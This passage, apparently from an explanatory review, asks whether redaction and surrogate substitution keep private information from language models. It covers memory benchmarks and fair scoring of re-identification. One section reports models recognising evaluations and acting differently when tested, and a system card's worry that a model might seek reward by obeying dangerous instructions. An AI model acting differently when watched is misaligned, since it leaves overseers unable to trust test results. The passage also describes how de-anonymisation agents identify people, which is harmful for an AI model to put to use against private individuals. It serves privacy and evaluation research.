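Even 0 successes in 53 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for AURA and warn that stronger attackers may find clues that the attackers they tested missed. Nobody can take back a published interview, and meanwhile models improve and more evidence appears on the web.

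### False details instead of gaps

A redacted message shows where something is missing. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that instead replaces private details with invented ones of the same kind. The program runs on the user's computer, changes the message before a remote model receives it, and restores the true details in the reply. In a trial with 100 messages containing 196 private details, an attacking model recovered none of the details. It recovered three (1.5%) when the messages used placeholders such as "[PERSON]" instead.

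The difference between zero and three recoveries is too small to show that invented details are safer. If both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would come from the placeholders about one time in eight. The attacker was a small model, Claude Haiku, and there is no mention of it having web search.

A randomly generated name contains no information about the real one, so Jathanna argues that a stronger model would do no better. But the rest of the message may still reveal the real name. The attacker recovered 2 of 17 place names behind placeholders, apparently from the surrounding text, and a good clue in that text would remain if a false name replaced the placeholder. For example, if the customer's city were changed to "Denver" but the message still mentioned the Eiffel Tower, a reader would probably not believe that the city was Denver.

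One of the program's rules also invalidates the argument. For requests such as finding a nearby pharmacy, the program moves the house number up or down by two to eight instead of inventing an address. Anyone who knows this rule can narrow the true number down to 14 possibilities, which leaves less than 4 bits of uncertainty.

The trial supports the narrower claim that a social security number is safe once the program has replaced it, provided the number appears nowhere else in the message, in the model's training data or on the web. Most of the information that identifies the interviewees in the Anthropic data does not meet that condition.

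### Losing track of earlier observations

Language models can also miss information that is plainly in their history. *Beyond the Current Observation* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RNG-Bench, a set of two games. In Matching Pairs, the model turns over two cards at a time on a grid, and they turn face down again if they do not match. To play well, it has to remember where each card was. In the second game, a maze, the model sees only the view ahead and has to build a map. The earlier observations stay in its context, which can grow to about 128,000 tokens and 350 images.

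The table shows the results for a board of 100 cards and a maze of 13 × 13 cells.

| Model | Pairs matched | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 50% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 43.2% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.3% | 0% |

To find out whether forgetting was to blame, Ding and colleagues also ran the games with the hidden state written into the prompt at every step. Their version of the memory gap is

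(1 − S/S*) × 100%,

where S is the normal score and S* the score with the hidden state supplied. Supplying it closed a gap of 46 to 51 points in Matching Pairs and 31 to 41 in the maze. In Matching Pairs the hidden state consists of cards the model has already seen, so a perfect memory would have closed the same gap. In the maze it includes the layout, and a map that showed passages the model had not yet visited would give it more than any memory could.

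These scores are weak evidence that a mask will keep information from a model. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on recorded games raised its share of matched pairs from 0% to 29.5% on boards larger than any it had trained on. An agent that could write notes might not need this training, because it could list the cards seen so far. The five models are also no longer the newest.

*DiG-bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in working out hidden rules. Its 70 small text games keep the full history on view, and the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. Gemini won 18 games without being told the rules and 69 when told them, so it had little trouble playing once it understood the games. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, so a player could find the necessary evidence. Gemini may have struggled to infer the rules or to choose useful experiments, and the totals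 do not distinguish between the two.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A planner acts the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief, but nothing forces a language model to do so, because it chooses its action from the whole context. Irrelevant differences, such as the order in which it saw two cards, can change what it does. The probes described earlier found good approximations to beliefs inside language models, but those models only had to predict long sequences of letters rather than choose actions.

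Language models can re-identify strangers from text yet lose track of cards in a game, probably because the search agent can check its work. Once it has a candidate, it can compare that person with the text repeatedly, so a single wrong detail need not matter. A player who misremembers one card cannot check it first and wastes a turn. A designer who wants to know whether a model will recover some information should test it on a task with the same structure, since success or failure on the other kind is weak evidence.

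### Recognising a test

Developers also try to keep a model from knowing whether it is being tested. They leave that information out of the prompt, but an artificial scenario can contain clues. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a September 2025 article in Transformer, reported that in one kind of test the Anthropic model said about 13% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, much more often than earlier models did.

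The model's inference that it was being tested also seemed to affect its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, its outputs expressed this suspicion less and in some cases its behaviour was worse, though still at least as good as that of its predecessors.

Models have since come to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, says the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also reported significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words, so counting only what models say underestimates how often they recognise tests.

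OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists awareness of evaluation as one reason for caution about the model's alignment results. The model's successor showed more signs of this awareness, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI also describes how a model could correctly infer that a test concerns alignment but wrongly conclude that it will earn reward for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

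A figure like 13% measures recognition only when compared with the rate in ordinary conversations. If the model voiced the same suspicion in 13% of those too, its remarks would not help identify which conversations were tests.

### Scoring a recovery fairly

A model can give the right answer by guessing a common one, without having recovered the withheld information. Treutlein and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the questions. To score the answer "Paris" for City 50337, they can count how often the model also answers "Paris" for the other numbered cities. A model that says "Paris" every time gets no credit. The designer should make this comparison separately for each kind of fact, because a guess at a person's gender is right about half the time and a guess at a bank account number almost never is.

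Wrong answers have to count too. Two common measures are

recall = right answers / all cases
precision = right answers / answers given.

The Hacker News agent had a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Which matters more depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer scores 0. An agent that is right with probability p should then answer only if

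p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the Hacker News agent scores 226 − 25 = 201 points. With c = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and its actual answers earn 226 − 9 × 25 = 1 point over all 338 people. That is hardly a success if a false accusation would do serious harm. For an agent that reports probabilities, the loss used earlier to search for leaks also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Being 99% sure of the right answer adds 0.01 bits to the loss, while being 99% sure of a wrong one adds at least 6.6 bits.

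Precision also depends on how many accounts belong to someone the agent could find. Every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn page. Suppose that only 10 in 100 real accounts belong to someone the agent could find, and that it names a wrong person for 7.4% of all accounts, as it did in the test. It would then name about 6.7 people correctly and 7.4 wrongly, so its precision would fall from 90% to 47%. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real accounts, but precision could fall even if it does.

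Finally, a right answer does not show where the model got the information. The designer can ask the same questions without the redacted text, with it, and with both the text and web search. The score without the text reflects the model's prior knowledge and guesses, and if that score is already high, better redaction will not help. The gain from adding the text measures what the redaction failed to hide from that model, and any further gain measures what search adds.
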